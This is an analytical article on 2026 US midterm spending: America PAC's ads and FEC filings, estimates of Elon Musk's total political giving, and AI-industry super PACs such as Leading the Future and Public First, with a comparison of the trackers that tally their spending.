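A Schedule E entry lists an ad's cost and the candidate it concerns, but not its script. To learn what America PAC was telling voters, people had to look at the ads themselves or at reporting on them.

The first video ads attacked Talarico in Texas, Sherrod Brown in Ohio, Josh Turek in Iowa and Mary Peltola in Alaska over transgender issues, including transgender athletes and gender-transition care. These issues had been much less prominent in other Republican Senate ads until then, according to AdImpact data cited by Axios.

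Maine was missing from this list, although America PAC had spent more on printing there than in any state except Texas. Ranking races by dollars spent would have put Maine near the top in early September, but it would not have shown that the group was using different methods in different places.

The Advocate, an LGBTQ magazine, wrote that the group's early midterm spending appeared to focus "almost exclusively" on attacks involving transgender rights. That reasonably describes the video ads but overstates the focus of the spending as a whole, because the group had also paid for registration ads and for printing in about 15 races, and the filings do not show what was printed.

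Axios reported that the aim was to get Republicans to vote, rather than to win over people who might support a Democrat. Spending listed as opposing Talarico may therefore have gone to an ad that wasn't expected to change his supporters' minds. Schedule E has no field that separates persuasion from turnout, so the two look the same in the data.

Axios described America PAC's focus on transgender issues as at odds with what voters said they cared about, since the economy dominated their concerns and transgender issues barely registered. Republicans believed that a 2024 Trump campaign ad with the line "Kamala is for they/them" had done Harris great damage. The average voter's concerns are a weak test of an ad meant for a selected group of Republicans, who may respond strongly to an issue that most people rank low. But the success of one ad in a presidential race two years earlier is also weak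 evidence that the subject would work in 2026, especially as Republicans were facing widespread anger over prices and the Iran war.

By 22 September the ads had targeted five Democrats, and journalists had begun to check the ads' accuracy. The newsletter Popular Information concluded that they relied on distorted votes, missing context and at least one doctored quotation, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk's massive Senate ad blitz caught doctoring quotes and twisting votes* (2026). A spending tracker would not show any of this, because it lists a payee, a date and an amount whether or not an ad is accurate.

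ABC57 reported that America PAC also criticized Talarico in posts on X, arguing that his views were out of touch with Texas voters. Posting from its own account costs a group almost nothing, so a spending tracker would show little or none of this activity. X was particularly convenient for the group because Musk owned it.

An ad in the Texas race showed Talarico saying that the Mexican border should have "a giant welcome mat out front". PolitiFact's fact check *Did James Talarico say US border should have ‘a giant welcome mat’?* (Tuquero, 2026) found that the ad had left out the rest of his remark, in which he said there should also be a "lock on the door". PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly False.

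That ad was Paxton's own. It came out in May, about three months before the first payments America PAC reported for the midterms, so its cost would not be in the group's filings. Viewers who saw the clip alongside America PAC's ads in the autumn could easily have thought one organisation made them all. The public filings are quite reliable for telling the two apart, because each payer has to report its spending under its own name.

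### The result in Texas

Talarico won. The Stochastic Parrot compared how 19 outlets covered Musk's midterm spending and found that most did not judge it, but all that did called it a loss. That is a fair description of the result, but a much weaker measure of what America PAC's money did, because nobody knows how Paxton would have done without it.

The filings don't show how many votes America PAC's spending gained. As a hypothetical example, suppose eight million people vote and Paxton loses by three points after the group spends $61 million. If he would have lost by five points without the group, it gained him a net 160,000 votes at about $380 each. If he would have lost by three points anyway, it gained him none, though the filings and the winner would be the same.

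Groups also tend to spend most where their candidate is at risk of losing. Talarico had held a narrow lead in the polls since mid-April, according to a tracker cited by The Standard, and Paxton was well behind in fundraising when America PAC started spending. The races with the most outside spending will therefore include many weak candidates, some of whom will lose however well the groups spend. Wins call for the same caution, because almost any spending would look effective if the candidate was already safe.

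Musk's involvement may have hurt Paxton. Democrats had said in advance that it would hurt Republicans. The day after the first disclosures, the party's House campaign committee put out a news release naming Republicans who benefited from his money, and a spokesman for its main House super PAC told CNN that Musk would be "a drag on any Republican campaign". Democrats had an obvious interest in saying so, but Schouten and Svitek also found Republicans who privately hoped Musk would keep a lower profile than before, which suggests the worry was not just a Democratic talking point.

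The Democratic spokesman pointed to the 2025 Wisconsin Supreme Court race, which Musk's candidate lost by 10 points despite a high-profile effort by Musk. Like the Texas result, this shows that his money and attention were not enough to win, but not whether they made the margin larger or smaller.

Measuring America PAC's effect on voters would require separating its work from that of other groups and the campaigns. MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, put $10 million into streaming and digital ads in the Texas race in early September, half supporting Paxton and half attacking Talarico. The main Senate Republican super PAC later took over much of the television advertising. A Texan who decided in late October to vote for Paxton had probably seen material from several of these groups and from both campaigns.

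A turnout campaign can also affect races other than the one named in the filing. A Republican who went to the polls because of an ad about Talarico could vote for a House candidate on the same ballot. America PAC said its priority was Republican control of both chambers, so judging it by one Senate seat leaves out part of its goal.

James Dickey, a former chairman of the Texas Republican Party, told CNN in September that money was "necessary but not sufficient to win an election". He was playing down Paxton's fundraising problems and cited well-funded Democrats who had lost statewide races in Texas. The same point applied to Paxton two months later.

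The group itself could have learned more about its effect on turnout. Campaigns commonly test this by sending no mail or canvassers to a randomly chosen set of voters, then comparing their turnout with that of the voters they contacted. This is possible because public voter records show who voted, though not for whom. An outsider could not run the same test with FEC data because the filings list the cost of a mailing but not the recipients' names.

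## Musk's political money outside America PAC's reported ads

America PAC was only one of the groups Musk funded in 2026. By 14 October he had given about $446 million to Republican causes for the cycle, including $216 million, or about 48%, to America PAC. A page showing the group's ads, mailers and texts would have accounted for less than that $216 million, because America PAC had not spent all its money and had spent a good deal on other things.

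### Why the totals differ

Between mid-October and early December, news outlets published estimates of Musk's giving ranging from $366 million to $515 million. The estimates differ mostly because the outlets used different cutoff dates and only some counted groups that do not file with the FEC.

| Total | Published | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About $366 million | 13 October | Giving known at that point |
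| $445.6 million | Early November | Federal filings through 14 October |
| $474 million | 2 November | The same federal period, plus tax and state records |
| $486 million | 3 December | Federal filings, including the end of the campaign |
| $515 million | 4 December | Apparently the $474 million count plus the end of the campaign |

*How Elon Musk Learned to Love Political Spending Again* (de Guzman, 2026) gives the $366 million figure, and later counts were nearly $80 million higher. Most of the increase was probably money Musk had already given but that committees had only just disclosed. The later counts' federal data stopped on October 14, so they are not evidence that he gave $80 million in the second half of the month.

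The $445.6 million in Mesa's article comes only from federal filings. According to EconoTimes' *Musk’s $446 Million Midterm Contributions Put Super PAC Power in Focus* (2026), the Guardian counted $445.77 million "through Oct. 29", but October 29 is almost certainly the date of the count rather than the date of the last gift included.

*'I've done enough'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a wider count by The New York Times, which added Internal Revenue Service and state records and reached $474 million. State efforts in Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin account for roughly $16 million of the extra $28 million. The rest probably went to other groups that do not report to the FEC, though small differences in method could explain some of it. The Times thought even this total was almost certainly too low, partly because Musk had also given dark money.

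Committees disclosed Musk's last gifts in early December. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) cites Bloomberg's total of $486 million, which included $41 million from the final days of the campaign. Bloomberg's figure came from FEC data, according to Kommersant's *Маск потратил $486 млн на поддержку республиканцев на выборах в Конгресс* (2026). The next day, Porter's *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed* (2026) put the total at $515 million and cited CNBC for $40.9 million in late giving.

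These two December totals most likely differ because the outlets started from different October counts, though they agreed about the new money. Adding the late $40.9 million to the federal count of $445.6 million gives $486.5 million, and adding it to the Times' $474 million gives $514.9 million. 14ymedio's *Elon Musk donó más de 500 millones de dólares en las elecciones* (2026) also reported more than $500 million, which fits the wider count.

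America PAC refunded $20 million to Musk after the election, CNBC reported. Neither December total seems to subtract the refund. Subtracting it would lower them to about $466 million and $495 million, so "more than half a billion" describes his contributions before the refund better than his net cost.

Calling all of this midterm money is also slightly imprecise. The Times' count begins on 1 January 2025, and America PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025) for the first half of that year shows that Musk had given the group about $45.3 million by the end of June. He made five cash gifts totaling almost $18 million between 18 February and 11 April, around the time of the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2025 and more than a year before America PAC reported any midterm ads.

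### Where the money went

Three groups received almost nine-tenths of Musk's money in the Times' count.

| Recipient | Amount | Share of $474 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| America PAC | $216 million | 46% |
| Senate Leadership Fund | $168 million | 35% |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | $30 million | 6% |
| Other Republican groups and candidates | $44 million | 9% |
| State efforts in Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin | $16 million | 3% |

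The Senate Leadership Fund is the main super PAC supporting Senate Republicans, and the Congressional Leadership Fund is its House counterpart. Both buy ads under their own names and file their own reports, so a tracker that follows America PAC's committee number would show none of this $198 million.

### The transfers to Texas PAC

CBS News' *Elon Musk donates over $150 million to Senate GOP group* reported on 15 October that Musk had given the Senate Leadership Fund $158 million the month before. He gave it in two gifts of $75 million and $83 million. One day after each gift, the fund sent the same amount to Texas PAC, a group supporting Ken Paxton, according to a Black Mesa Research Labs analysis that EconoTimes cites.

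The filings do not show that Musk earmarked the money (told the fund where to send it) or arranged the transfers. But two matching sums, each a day apart, are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The fund may have asked him to pay for a plan for Texas, or he may have offered the money to help Paxton, and the records would look the same in both cases.

Connecting a Texas PAC ad to Musk took two further steps. Texas PAC's report listed the Senate Leadership Fund as a donor, and the fund's report listed Musk. Searching for Musk's name among Texas PAC's donors would not have turned up the $158 million.

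Adding the fund's receipts to Texas PAC's receipts and its ads could also count the same $158 million three times.

News coverage often left out that other people decided which ads to buy with Musk's contributions. ABC News' *How Elon Musk is bankrolling GOP’s hopes in Texas Senate race* (2026), for example, described Musk as spending more than $150 million against Talarico, which still gives a fair idea of his role.

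The New York Times put Musk's total support for Paxton at about $212 million, including America PAC's disclosed spending on the race. Adding that spending to Musk's gifts to other groups is reasonable as long as the total leaves out his gifts to America PAC, so that it doesn't count the same money twice.

The Guardian reported that America PAC itself spent about $61 million in Texas, while the Daily Signal reported $45 million. Subtracting the $158 million from $212 million leaves $54 million, and subtracting the $10 million that Musk's trust gave to Lone Star Liberty PAC, which also supported Paxton, leaves $44 million. The Times' total therefore seems more consistent with the Daily Signal's figure, although it may be based on older spending reports than the Guardian's.

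### Smaller gifts

The $10 million for Lone Star Liberty PAC came from a trust, so a program that searched only for gifts under Musk's own name could miss it. In January 2026 he gave another $10 million to a super PAC backing Nate Morris for the Senate in Kentucky. Andy Barr won the Republican nomination instead, and then the seat. Mesa also mentions gifts to groups active in Alaska.

Some of the money went to state politics, which the FEC does not regulate. Texas does not limit what an individual may give a candidate for governor, and Musk gave $5 million to Greg Abbott, the Republican incumbent. The campaign of Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, said Musk had given Abbott $5.5 million in all and was his largest donor of the cycle. The Times counted $12.3 million in gifts to Texas political groups on top of the $212 million for Paxton, bringing Musk's Texas total to about $224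 million.

Musk had backed 106 candidates in the midterms, 44 of whom lost, according to a BBC count that Porter cites. America PAC's own spending notices covered far fewer candidates in early September, when its first payments for printing supported about 15. The group added many races later, but its notices would still omit candidates Musk helped only through other committees or direct gifts.

### United States of America Inc.

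Besides the cash Musk gave in his own name, America PAC received large in-kind gifts from United States of America Inc., which Mesa calls a nonprofit that Musk controls. In-kind gifts are goods or services instead of money.

In 2025 they came to $29.1 million, about 60% of everything Musk gave America PAC that year. America PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the second half of 2025 lists $1.25 million in "petition incentives" and $473,000 in administrative support for petitions. By the spring of 2026 the company was paying for things that look more like groundwork for a campaign. America PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for April through June lists about $375,000 in voter data consulting and $33,000 in web services provided by the company.

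America PAC lists each of these gifts twice, first under the company's name and then under Musk's, with the note "partnership attribution". Committees normally use that label when a gift comes from a partnership and the law treats its members as the donors, which seems inconsistent with the description of the company as a nonprofit. Whatever the company's legal form, these gifts were not dark money, because anyone reading the report could see that America PAC attributed them to Musk.

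The second entry is for information only, and America PAC counts the money once in its totals. A program that added up every line would count it twice, giving $4.6 million in itemised contributions for the second half of 2025 instead of the correct $2.9 million. For the whole of 2025, adding the company's total to Musk's would give $77.3 million instead of $48.2 million.

In-kind gifts also make a group's cash flow look larger than it is, because committees report them as both contributions and disbursements. America PAC reported $50.2 million in disbursements in 2025, but $29.1 million of that matched the company's gifts, so only about $21.1 million left the group's bank account.

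### What America PAC spent

Between 1 January 2025 and 14 October 2026, America PAC received $215.97 million from individuals and disbursed $171.69 million, according to the FEC summary that EconoTimes cites. It had $46.51 million left, counting the $2.2 million it held at the start of 2025.

The group's earlier reports show that it disbursed $47.4 million in the first half of 2025, $2.8 million in the second half and $2.1 million in the first half of 2026. That leaves about $119.4 million for 1 July to 14 October 2026.

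Until July 2026, almost none of this spending went to ads for or against federal candidates. Of $52.3 million in disbursements, America PAC classed only $87,134 as independent expenditures, all in the first half of 2025. A tracker that counts only independent expenditures would have missed nearly a third of what the group had disbursed by mid-October, even if it had started in January 2025.

In the 2025 reports, about $37.4 million of the rest was operating expenditures, which can include staff, consultants, software and the petition payments. The other $12.7 million was "other disbursements", a line on the FEC form that covers donations to state politics. All of it fell in the first half of 2025, so it most likely went to the Wisconsin Supreme Court race. Ads about that race are not independent expenditures under federal law, because a state judge is not a candidate for federal office.

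A large gap between these categories is not unusual for a super PAC, especially in a year without federal general elections. FEC's *Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs)* (2026) lists both amounts for 2025. Law Enforcement for a Safer America PAC disbursed about $2.66 million, of which $213,880, or 8%, went to independent expenditures. People for Integrity in Government disbursed $206,071, of which all but $688 went to independent expenditures. The share of spending that a tracker will catch therefore varies widely among super PACs.

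The categories also can't be added together, because they often count the same dollars. Adding America PAC's $216 million in contributions, its $171.7 million in disbursements and the Guardian's $61 million figure for Texas would give about $449 million. That happens to be close to Musk's total giving, but America PAC had only about $218 million available.

At least one published total double-counts money for America PAC. AiSeek's *マスク氏の共和党系政治献金、少なくとも4億4500万ドルに* (2026), a machine-written summary, adds $77 million for America PAC to Musk's $445 million to get more than $522 million. But the $445 million already included his gifts to America PAC, which were far more than $77 million.

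### The Texas field campaign

Mesa writes that America PAC built a field campaign in Texas that the Republican Party depended on to turn out its voters. Whether a tracker showed this work depends on where the group reported the spending.

If the group paid canvassers to urge people to vote for Paxton without planning the work with his campaign, the cost belonged on Schedule E, like that of an ad. If it did plan the work with the campaign, as the FEC's 2024 ruling allows, it could not certify that the spending was independent and would normally report it as an operating expenditure. A tracker built on 24-hour and 48-hour notices would not include that spending. The costs of recruiting canvassers and renting an office usually would not appear in the notices either.

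The only separate figure for canvassing comes from AiSeek, so it is not very reliable. According to AiSeek's summary, America PAC has spent $43.2 million on door-to-door work across the country since August, and $8.8 million on digital media and texts. If that is roughly right, the group spent about five times as much on canvassing as on digital media and texts.

These figures also suggest that much of the canvassing did appear on Schedule E. The Guardian's $61 million for Texas came from filings that named Paxton or Talarico. Even if all of the $8.8 million had gone to Texas, some $52 million would remain. Without canvassing, nearly all of that would have to be mail and other printing. At 50 cents each, $52 million would buy about 104 million mailers. America PAC probably did not send that many to a state with fewer than 20 million registered voters.

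The argument is weaker if the group's Texas spending was closer to $45 million, and the two sets of figures may have different end dates. But America PAC reported canvassing on Schedule E in 2024, and the simplest explanation is that it did so again for at least a large part of its Texas work.

It is also uncertain whether some printing bills were for mail. In a 46-page notice filed on 5 October, America PAC listed $28,001.36 for "printing/postage" under the name of David Valadao, a House candidate in California, and $12,220.20 for "printing" in an Arizona race. The first payment was clearly for mail, but the second could have been for leaflets that canvassers handed out.

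### The tracker's share

A tracker of America PAC could show more or less of Musk's money, depending on which of the group's figures is compared with his giving. The table uses the federal total of $445.6 million because that total and the group's accounts end on the same day.

| Through 14 October 2026 | Amount | Compared with Musk's giving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| America PAC's contributions from individuals | $216.0 million | 48% |
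| Its disbursements since January 2025 | $171.7 million | 39% |
| Its disbursements since July 2026 | $119.4 million | 27% |

The 27% is close to the largest share that a tracker of independent expenditures could capture, because America PAC had reported almost none before July. The true share could be slightly higher if the notices included large bills the group had not yet paid. It was more likely lower, since some of the $119.4 million must have gone on staff, software and other overheads. The lower estimate of America PAC's spending in Texas alone, about $45 million, gives a rough minimum of 10% of Musk's giving, although it may include some spending after 14 October.

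By mid-October, such a tracker probably showed between a tenth and a quarter of the money Musk had put into politics since the start of 2025. America PAC received 48% of his contributions, but that share overstates what the tracker covered because it includes unspent cash and the petition and Wisconsin money from 2025.

America PAC's share of Musk's political money may have risen towards the end. Musk gave the group $37.8 million in two payments in the final weeks, and he made $3.1 million in in-kind contributions just after the election. If the in-kind contributions also went to America PAC, it received about $257 million of the $486.5 million in the final federal count, or 53%. Subtracting the refund from both figures gives 51%.

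Refunds also count toward a committee's total disbursements on the FEC form, so this one would add $20 million to America PAC's total without paying for any ads, mail or canvassing. After the refund, the group had at most about $64 million of its October cash and Musk's late payments to spend on the end of the campaign. If it had spent all of that on independent expenditures, along with everything it had disbursed since July, the tracker would have shown about $184 million, or 39% of what Musk gave to federal groups and did not get back.

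## AI-industry super PACs and the trackers that followed them

Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2025–26 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Guardian counted $61 million in spending by America PAC on the Texas Senate race alone. At least five websites tracked the AI super PACs' money, and their totals often differed by millions of dollars.

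### The two main networks

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors are Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI; the firm's two founders; and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. It funds two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Each received $5 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

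The network argues that a patchwork of state rules would slow American developers and help China overtake them. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, say the national framework they want would also protect users and families. According to Citation Needed's *Networks*, Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, and the two share a strategist. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the Fairshake model as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who want stricter rules and rewarding allies in both parties.

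Published figures for the network's fundraising range from $75.8 million for its three federal super PACs to more than $140 million, the network's own figure, which includes affiliated groups. In October, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after pressure from tech workers. After the election, *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) still listed $25 million from the Brockmans, so the withdrawn money was probably a second gift.

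The rival network formed in response. Public First Action, a nonprofit, backs three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and Public First, which is bipartisan. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the party-specific groups. The Texas Tribune reported that the network wants to preserve states' power to regulate AI, protect whistleblowers and require developers of advanced AI to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing. Supporters of state rules also argue that states can act faster than a deadlocked Congress.

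Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and $40 million in all, according to Gage. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. Axios reports that Public First Action gave Jobs and Democracy PAC nearly $10 million in the second quarter. If the restriction covered all of Anthropic's money, that $10 million would have come from other donors. Critics cited by Citation Needed say the policies Anthropic favours would help its own business. People make the same complaint about Leading the Future's donors, though both groups' donors may also sincerely believe in the policies they support.

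The AI networks did not always back the same candidates as Musk. American Mission spent at least $676,000 supporting Andy Barr in the Kentucky Senate primary, while Musk funded a group backing Nate Morris. In Texas, however, American Mission supported Chris Gober, the lawyer who had filed America PAC's founding paperwork. It reported spending about $747,000 on Gober's primary, but The Texas Tribune cites an AdImpact estimate that airing the group's main ad cost $372,000. The remainder could have paid for production, other ads, mail or texts.

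### Meta and the groups opposing industry money

Meta funded its own groups. Forge the Future worked on state races in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow did the same in Illinois. Two others, American Tech Excellence with $45 million and META California with $20 million, were dormant in June.

Two newer super PACs attacked candidates they linked to the AI industry. Democratic organisers founded one of them, Guardrails Alliance, which draws on tech workers and on unions of teachers and professors. It had nearly $400,000 in cash at the end of June. In October it announced $1.2 million in online and streaming ads against three candidates Leading the Future had backed: Aaron Flint in Montana, Jay Feely in Arizona and Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat, in California.

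Tomorrow Together launched in September under Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. It put $4 million into attacking four House Republicans for siding with the AI industry, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026). Gold (2026) reported another $2.5 million in spending against Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*. Husted was also among the first candidates America PAC had spent money to support.

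Public First tries to elect candidates in both parties who favour regulation, whereas these two groups want to make AI-industry support hurt candidates. To test this idea, Guardrails Alliance commissioned a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped them, according to the Intercept, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). This is fairly weak evidence of how people vote, because the group had an interest in the result and most voters never learn who paid for an ad.

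### The trackers

Transformer's AI Campaign Finance Tracker collects new data every six hours. It covers a list of PACs that its makers choose by hand from filings, news reports and company disclosures, so a new group won't appear until someone adds it. The tracker includes independent expenditures, transfers between PACs, and donations from AI companies' employees, who are identified by the employer they name on the form.

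The tracker sorts groups into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". Gage objects that these labels hide differences between the groups. For example, the tracker labels both Public First and Tomorrow Together pro-safety, although one backed several Republicans and the other attacked only Republicans.

*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) lists no author. It is billed as updated daily and covers Leading the Future, Public First and Meta's groups. Unlike the other trackers, it includes filings from Texas and Illinois state agencies as well as federal ones. The title and a link to a pledge against AI money show a clear bias against the industry's political spending, but the log of filings is detailed and often gives the medium as well as the amount.

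Some of those entries can be checked against Transformer's. On 16 March, Transformer listed payments of $256,692 and $83,799 by Think Big against Alex Bores, a candidate in New York. The *Bid to Buy* log has a single entry, dated a day earlier, for $341,000 in digital and print ads against him. Rounded to the nearest thousand, the two payments add up to the same amount, so both sites' entries almost certainly come from the same filing.

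Demand Progress, an advocacy group, launched AI Money Watch on 10 June to track Leading the Future, according to Radio Free's *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026). In a race where both networks spent heavily, the tracker would show only one side's spending.

OpenSecrets, the nonprofit that published counts of America PAC's spending in 2024, also tallies AI-focused super PACs from federal filings. Its figures for congressional races exclude state contests.

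The $79 million total comes from Tech Influence Watch, which the writer Molly White runs. She expanded it from Follow the Crypto, so it covers both crypto and AI. It shows $526.6 million in contributions from companies and people in the two industries, and White warns against adding that figure to the money PACs have raised or spent.

A summer version of the site listed Public First's super PACs as having raised $9.2 million and spent $20.8 million. Most contributions appear only in regular reports, so a group that raises and spends money quickly can appear to have spent more than it raised without having gone into debt.

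### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Bores, a state assembly member and former employee of the data company Palantir, co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which makes AI companies report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary was likely to decide who won the seat.

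Think Big attacked him, and Jobs and Democracy PAC supported him. The *Bid to Buy* log gives the following running totals.

| Date of log entry | Jobs and Democracy, for Bores | Think Big, against Bores | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 June | $3.03 million | $4.06 million | $7.1 million |
| 5 June | $3.49 million | $6.3 million | $9.8 million |
| 12 June | $4.37 million | about $6.6 million | $10.93 million |
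| 17 June | $6.85 million | $7.81 million | $14.66 million |
| 19 June | $8.33 million | $8.15 million | $16.48 million |
| 22 June | $10.8 million | $8.1 million | $18.9 million |

Bores's opponents outspent Jobs and Democracy until about four days before the vote on 23 June, when Jobs and Democracy pulled well ahead. More than 70% of what it had spent by 22 June came in the last three weeks, so a reader who checked at the start of the month would have badly misjudged the final balance.

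Guardrails Alliance (2026) published a map with data through May. Its total for the race, $7.02 million, is close to the *Bid to Buy* figure for 1 June, but it lists $4.16 million supporting Bores and $2.86 million opposing him, roughly the reverse of the other site's split. The map's labels were most likely swapped. White's expanded tracker, launched in June, also showed Think Big as the larger spender, with $6.3 million of a combined total just under $10 million.

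### What single filings bought

The log also shows how the money was split among media in early June.

| Group and date of spending | TV | Digital | Mail | Production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think Big, filing of 3 June | about $2 million | $23,000 | $82,000 | $20,000 |
| Jobs and Democracy, 2–3 June | $154,000 | $159,000 | $147,000 | none listed |
| Jobs and Democracy, 9 June | $213,000 | $209,000 | none listed | $36,000 |
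| Jobs and Democracy, 10 June | $264,000 | none listed | $153,000 | none listed |
| Jobs and Democracy, 11 June | $349,000 | $949,000 | none listed | $36,000 |

Think Big put about 94% of the money in its filing into television. One filing is a poor guide to a group's overall mix, even within the same fortnight. Jobs and Democracy divided its money almost equally among TV, digital and mail on 2–3 June, but put 71% into digital on 11 June. Over the four rows, it spent 49% on digital, 37% on TV, 11% on mail and 3% on production.

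Texts were a small part of the campaign against Bores. Think Big paid about $50,000 for them in March, and an entry from early May lists a $40,000 payment.

The log has two entries in late April, six days apart, for Jobs and Democracy purchases of $147,000 in TV ads and $115,000 in digital ads. The site treats them as separate, nearly identical rounds, though a crude duplicate filter could have deleted one.

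### What each side had spent by the vote

According to Stan, Leading the Future's side spent a little over $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a lower combined figure for the two networks, $21.3 million. *Bid to Buy* gives a still lower figure, $18.9 million, probably because its count stopped the day before the vote, when reports of late spending were still arriving.

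WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report, contains three different totals for the race. A caption gives more than $15 million for groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, the text gives more than $23 million for the same groups, and another passage gives more than $29 million for AI and tech groups in general. The caption probably dates from an earlier version, since $15 million fits the log's total for about 17 June.

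The $29 million also includes spending by other groups. The crypto investor Chris Larsen launched You Can Push Back, a super PAC that spent $3.3 million supporting Bores. That leaves nearly $3 million, some of which may have come from Dream NYC, a group whose donors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. With Larsen's money included, Bores's supporters outspent Think Big by more than two to one.

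Bores still lost, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another assembly member. In March, both networks had given polls to Transformer suggesting that their ads were working, and Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* found the results starkly different. The NPR report suggests that the ads mainly made Bores better known. If so, Think Big's attacks may have helped him at first, though the spending data can't show whether they did.

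It is also hard to call the result a victory for light regulation, because Lasher had co-sponsored the same state AI law and campaigned on AI safety. According to an article on the advocacy group Encode's website, the policy writer Dean Ball suggested that Lasher could be worse for the industry than Bores because he supports a moratorium on data centres.

White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the groups wanted to send a message to other candidates. On that view, defeating Bores could still be worth $8 million to Leading the Future if it made other politicians more cautious. Bores said it would have the opposite effect, because people had seen how ready others were to push back.

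### Comparing the totals

OpenSecrets' total for AI-focused super PACs was $43.3 million, the *Bid to Buy* total was $47.1 million on 22 June, and Transformer's was $72.3 million on 6 November. Splitting each total by side makes the differences easier to explain.

| Total | Industry side | Safety side | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenSecrets, $43.3 million | $23.5 million | $16.6 million | $3.2 million |
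| *Bid to Buy*, $47.1 million | $28.2 million, including $1.9 million from Meta | $18.9 million | None |
| Transformer, $72.3 million | $27.9 million | $44.4 million, including Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | None |

The $3.2 million OpenSecrets lists for other groups is most likely the money from Larsen's super PAC, since that figure is very close at $3.3 million. *Bid to Buy* left that group out but included Meta's state spending. Removing both leaves only the two main networks, at $40.1 million in the OpenSecrets count and $45.2 million in *Bid to Buy*. The gap grows from $3.8 million to $5.1 million because the choice of groups had offset part of the difference.

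Timing can explain the rest of the difference, because the NPR report's OpenSecrets figures look about a month older than its last update on 14 July. *Bid to Buy*'s entries of 17 and 19 June list about $2.9 million in new spending by Leading the Future's groups, which is roughly the gap between the two counts for that network. Jobs and Democracy's spending on Bores rose by almost $4 million between 17 and 22 June, which is more than the gap for Public First.

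Other counts from the same weeks also varied. Fortune (2026) put the total for AI-related super PACs above $50 million on 26 June, while CNBC (2026) counted at least $44 million from the two biggest groups by the end of June.

Business Insider's total of more than $65 million on 26 July is too high to be just an update of the June counts. Sledge puts the two networks' spending in all the primaries at $50.7 million, and adding Larsen's $3.3 million and Meta's $1.9 million brings that to about $56 million. Business Insider must have included other groups or other kinds of spending, possibly more of the money in state races.

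Transformer's $72.3 million total seems to undercount industry spending. *Bid to Buy* put Leading the Future's spending at $26.3 million on 22 June, and WIRED later put the network's general-election spending at about $10 million. Together these come to about $36 million, but Transformer shows only $27.9 million for the whole industry side. For the South Carolina Senate race, Gage found $3.2 million in spending by the network in Transformer's data and $4.8 million in press reports.

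Missing filings could cause this shortfall, as could a filter that removed genuine payments as duplicates. White's $79 million total is nearly $7 million higher than Transformer's, a difference about the size of the shortfall, though her list of groups may also differ.

Transformer's higher figure for the safety side has more to do with growth in spending and with which groups it includes. About $15 million of the $25.5 million difference from *Bid to Buy* comes from late spending on Bores, Larsen's super PAC, Tomorrow Together's ads and Guardrails Alliance's first ads. Much of the rest probably came from later races and smaller groups.

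Totals can also differ when a tracker misses an amendment. In March, Jobs and Democracy withdrew $1 million in reported spending against Jesse Jackson Jr., a House candidate in Illinois, by amending every line to zero.

### The general election

The networks pulled back after the primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Leading the Future had $34 million in cash at its last report. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen said the companies had underestimated public dislike of data centres and AI. His explanation is plausible, but he is a critic of the industry, and Leading the Future may also have been saving money for 2028.

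The results below are from Gage, and leave out the safe seats that Leading the Future's candidates won.

| Group | Succeeded | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Democrat Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Republicans Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First | Democrats Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener; Republican Pete Ricketts | Republicans Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer |
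| Guardrails Alliance | All five candidates it opposed lost | None |
| Tomorrow Together | All six candidates it opposed lost | None |

Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered. That depends on whether Moskowitz's race, in which Public First backed his opponent, Singer, counts as competitive. Counting endorsements as well as general-election spending would make Leading the Future's record worse, because Feely and Gomez also lost.

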